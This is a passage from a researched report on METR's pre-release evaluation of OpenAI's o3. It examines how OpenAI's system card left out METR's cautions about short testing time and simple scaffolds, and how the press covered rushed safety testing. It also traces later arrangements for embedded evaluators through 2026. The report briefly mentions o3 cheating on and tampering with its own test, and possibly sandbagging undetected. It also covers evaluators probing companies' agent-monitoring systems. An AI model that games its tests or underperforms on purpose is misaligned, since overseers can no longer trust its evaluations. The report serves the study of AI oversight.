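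METR could publish its cautions, so the gaps in the system card come from how OpenAI summarized them. Limited space explains some of the lost detail, since OpenAI had about a page for METR's whole evaluation and could reasonably describe one example of cheating and skip the others. Space is a poor explanation for the other two cautions, because METR's phrase about testing time takes five words and its remark about scaffolds takes one sentence. OpenAI's earlier o1 card had also included this kind of detail when it described METR's trouble with that model's tools.

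OpenAI may instead have chosen what to emphasize. It kept detailed warnings about the model, which cheated and might have been able to sandbag undetected, but dropped or generalized the warnings about how the test was run. OpenAI's launch schedule at least partly determined how long the test could last, and a company that wanted to avoid discussing its schedule might have written the same summary. But such a company would have had little reason to print the number of days, or to link twice to a report that called the time short. If OpenAI had wanted to look good, it could also have left out the more embarrassing finding that the model tampered with its own test.

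Or the two organizations may have disagreed about what mattered. METR had 15 days with o3, more than twice as long as with GPT-4.5, so OpenAI may have thought that was generous. OpenAI did not list METR's results among its evidence for the self-improvement category, so it would have had less reason than METR to worry that they were too low. It may also have thought that its general statement about lower bounds, two pages later, covered the scaffolds. This explanation accounts for both omissions and for what OpenAI kept, so it is slightly more convincing than a wish to avoid the subject, though both could be true.

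It's also possible that OpenAI simply summarized a draft of METR's o3 report, and that METR added or sharpened its cautions afterwards. METR gave OpenAI an early version of its findings on GPT-5 six days before publishing and a draft on Codex-Max five days before, and may have done the same with o3. Working from a draft might explain why OpenAI counted 15 days and METR three weeks. This is a guess, as no source describes drafts of the o3 report.

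METR hasn't publicly complained about the summary, but that doesn't help to choose between these explanations. OpenAI has said that it shows evaluators its summaries before publishing them, so METR may have asked for changes, and OpenAI may have accepted or refused them. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI developers on the basis of non-public information, so they probably wouldn't mention such an exchange. Any comments METR sent would be the best evidence of why OpenAI left the cautions out. Under terms like those OpenAI disclosed, METR would probably need OpenAI's permission to publish them.

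## How did the comparison feed the concern about shorter safety testing?

The comparison between METR's text and OpenAI's summary contributed almost nothing to the concern about shorter safety testing. That concern came from a Financial Times report published five days before the release of o3 and o4-mini, and journalists then added METR's remark about its testing time. This gave the story a named source, but METR's evidence supported only part of what the newspaper had reported.

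### The Financial Times report

Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate the newest models, down from several months. The article, which Goldbach (2025) reproduces on a personal blog in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person testing o3 at the time called the rush "reckless". People familiar with the matter blamed pressure from competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI.

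The sources seem to have been well informed about OpenAI's plans. They said the company might release o3 as early as the following week, and it did.

One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. METR's 15 days with o3 would have ended long before that. The Financial Times (2023) reported that one of GPT-4's outside testers connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model then suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. An expert has to think of such an experiment before anyone can run it, and no one can predict how long that will take.

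The sources also complained about how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI had committed to testing versions customized for misuse, such as one trained further on virology data to see whether it could help make a virus more transmissible. According to the article, OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites the o3-mini safety report, where OpenAI says GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after such training but gives no results for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the Financial Times that companies that skip these tests could be underestimating the worst risks of their models.

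The former employee's complaint about testing checkpoints instead of final models, and OpenAI's reply that the two hardly differed, also came from this article.

OpenAI said that automated tests and other efficiencies had made its evaluations faster, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". In a post about its revised Preparedness Framework that same month, OpenAI said it wanted more automation so that its evaluations could keep up with its models, which advances in reasoning allowed it to improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said experts would still carry out "deep dives". When a journalist asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated framework, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI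 Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and score. Repeating the same tests may be enough if a new model is only slightly better than the last one, and METR's later work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that a tester can repeat a whole set of tests within about a week. The argument is weaker for work that people have to do, such as reading transcripts or inventing new ways to misuse a model. By METR's measure, o3 was also a large improvement, with a time horizon about twice as long as o1's.

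The article's comparison with GPT-4 also needs care, because it sets six months, the length of a whole safety program, against less than a week, the shortest time that any tester of o3 had. OpenAI states in *Our approach to AI safety* that it spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety between the end of training and the release, which supports the article's figure. But this work spanned the whole organization and included fixing problems as well as finding them. Following one tester from GPT-4 to o3 would be a fairer comparison. METR worked on both models, but its public list of evaluations doesn't give the length of its work on GPT-4.

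OpenAI had also faced complaints about rushed testing the year before. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* relays a Washington Post report from that year that OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team ran its tests. A spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

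Other outlets lost some of the detail when they retold the Financial Times story. The Financial Times said that *some* testers of o3 had less than a week, whereas The Decoder wrote that testers had "just days" to evaluate it. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said that, according to researchers, OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. The complaint as Goldbach reproduces it is narrower and concerns specially trained versions of the newest models. OpenAI's system card for o3, published a few days later, includes several biological tests, so City AM's account was too broad.

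### How METR's remark joined the story

METR published its report on the day of the release, and TechCrunch opened its article with the remark about time, writing that METR suggested it "wasn't given much time" with o3. METR's own wording was more neutral. It described an evaluation "conducted in a relatively short time" and didn't say who decided how long it would last. TechCrunch's wording implies that OpenAI did, which is likely, since OpenAI controlled both the access and the release date.

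The reworded copy of the article, *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, shows how TechCrunch connected the remark with the earlier story. After METR's comments on time and scaffolds, it mentions reports that OpenAI was rushing independent evaluations because of competition, cites the Financial Times figure of less than a week, and notes that OpenAI had denied compromising on safety. Readers could easily conclude that METR had less than a week, although it had at least 15 days. TechCrunch's later clarification about o1 did not correct this impression.

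Judging by the same copy, TechCrunch also used the system card, but for OpenAI's account of Apollo Research's findings. It did not compare OpenAI's summary of METR's work with METR's own text. The press could report METR's warning about testing time without noticing that it was missing from the card.

One blogger, thezvi, compared the two texts in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, quoting OpenAI's summary and adding a note after "roughly 1%" that METR's estimate was between 1% and 2%. This supports The Decoder's report of the range and means that OpenAI gave only the lower end. thezvi calls the time for testing "clearly inadequate" and thinks METR's results probably underestimate o3.

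He says METR listed the short testing time and simple scaffolds as a minor limitation, but he considers them a major one because extra work had improved o1's results so much. If METR did call the limitation minor, the headlines gave it more prominence than METR had.

thezvi's criticism is mainly about the testing, and he doesn't accuse OpenAI of leaving METR's cautions out of its summary. He even praises the card for coming out on time, when Google had still not published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for including the work of outside groups. So the one comparison of the texts that someone published at the time corrected a number, but it didn't turn the omissions into a public complaint.

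thezvi also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies risks from AI, on a wider effect of short testing. It takes time to work out how to bring out a model's risky behavior, so if testers are always short of time, people may come to believe that models in general are safer than they are. Someone who had read only OpenAI's card would be more exposed to this mistake, because the card gives METR's reassuring conclusion without METR's remark about time.

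### How much of the report did METR confirm?

METR's account was easier to check than the anonymous ones because METR was named and had published its method a month earlier, and OpenAI's own card gave a figure for the length of the work. The Financial Times had eight sources, but readers couldn't check which models they had tested or for how long. Readers also can't tell whether any of the eight had a connection to METR, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

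METR, a well-known outside tester, confirmed a modest version of the claim about time. It had 15 days with o3 and called this short. The Financial Times had reported "less than a week" for only some testers, so METR's longer access doesn't contradict that figure.

METR's access to successive models did not get steadily shorter, but OpenAI could still have cut testing time since GPT-4, as the Financial Times reported. If OpenAI cut testing from months to days soon after GPT-4, it did so before the first METR evaluation whose length is known, so comparing METR's later evaluations would not reveal the change.

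METR's remark about simple scaffolds gives some support to the claim that tests had become less thorough. It shows that one evaluation could have been more thorough, but it doesn't show a decline. The time OpenAI allowed may not be the only thing that limited the evaluation, since a tester with more staff could do more in the same 15 days.

OpenAI itself provided the best confirmation of the complaint about checkpoints when it disclosed in the system card that METR had tested earlier ones. It continued the practice after o3, giving early checkpoints to outside assessors of GPT-5.

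METR's remark adds no evidence for the complaint about specially trained models and doesn't show why testing was short. The Financial Times sources blamed competition, but METR's quoted comments describe only the conditions of its work.

### What changed by late 2026

By late 2026, outside evaluators had begun to work inside AI companies as well as testing models shortly before release. The table gives the terms of four such assignments, as reported in METR's *Updates*, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A dash means these sources don't give the detail.

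| Evaluator and company | People and time | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, results published March 2026 | One person, three weeks | – | METR |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Two people, three weeks | A broad summary, with redactions by OpenAI | CNA |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six people, four months | Two reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request | thezvi |
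| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI | thezvi |

The three-week assignments were about as long as METR's evaluation of o3, so they did not give evaluators more time. They also involved different work: testing the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, rather than assessing how capable a new model was before its launch.

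Apollo's assignment is much larger. If all six people work on it full time for four months, they will do about 100 weeks of work, compared with a total of six for the two evaluators at OpenAI in the summer. The extra time addresses the concern about short testing, but Apollo also has a lot to cover. It will examine whether training encouraged a model to work against its developer, whether strong tests bring out such behavior, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

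All this work also depends less on a launch date. An evaluator who studies a model during training can find a problem before the company has announced a release. But such work doesn't give extra time to a group that tests the finished model just before launch, as METR did with o3. METR still does that kind of testing, and published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR says it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. The money could pay for more staff, but only a developer can provide earlier access.

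For the summer assignment at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had much deeper access than METR had for o3. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to competitors, which helps to explain such rules.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on 12 September. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, but thezvi argues that the agreements don't fulfill Altman's pledge. The assignments are short, the evaluators can't use the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety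 researcher whom thezvi quotes, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access.

OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and thezvi thinks this may be true. OpenAI also says that norms for this kind of work are not yet standardized. Even if the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, they could still give evaluators more access than METR had in 2025.

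Under its November agreement, METR will examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can choose its own priorities within that run and will have access to checkpoints and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR proposed. METR's wider proposal for assessing loss of control would address incomplete summaries by giving the public more evidence, but only if developers agree to take part. That proposal doesn't specify how long a model should be tested before release.

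According to thezvi, none of the four November assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. So they are unlikely to show whether it gives testers enough time before a release. Transluce's planned second assignment could come closer to showing this, because OpenAI intends to share information about how test results inform its release decisions.

The terms of the summer assignment did little to help readers who depend on summaries. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad account of it. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. METR had been more open about its GPT-5 report a year earlier, when a staff member listed the kinds of material it had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

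Apollo's terms come closer to fixing the gaps in the o3 card. Its two reports will include their limitations and any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

Under another rule, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had shortened a test to meet a launch date, Apollo couldn't publish this on the engineer's word alone. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

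These terms apply to what Apollo writes but not to OpenAI's summaries of it, so someone who reads only a system card could still miss Apollo's limitations.

METR writes the Frontier Risk Report itself, so readers depend less on a developer's summary. METR lists two exercises for the report, from February to March and from August to October 2026. These exercises don't lengthen the testing of any particular model before its release.

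More outside testing has helped OpenAI's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks the company first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". The ranking doesn't resolve the complaint the Financial Times reported, because a company can work with many testers without giving each of them enough time.

When the Financial Times published its story, there was no global standard for testing AI models, and OpenAI's arrangements with government safety institutes in the US and UK were voluntary. Of the later changes, the minimum of 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice addresses short testing most directly. However, a developer could meet that minimum and still leave an evaluator's warnings out of its summary.

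In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law, SB 53, by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. A violation could lead to fines of millions of dollars. If the group is right that the law makes such commitments enforceable, a company that promised outside testers a minimum amount of time could be penalized for giving them less.
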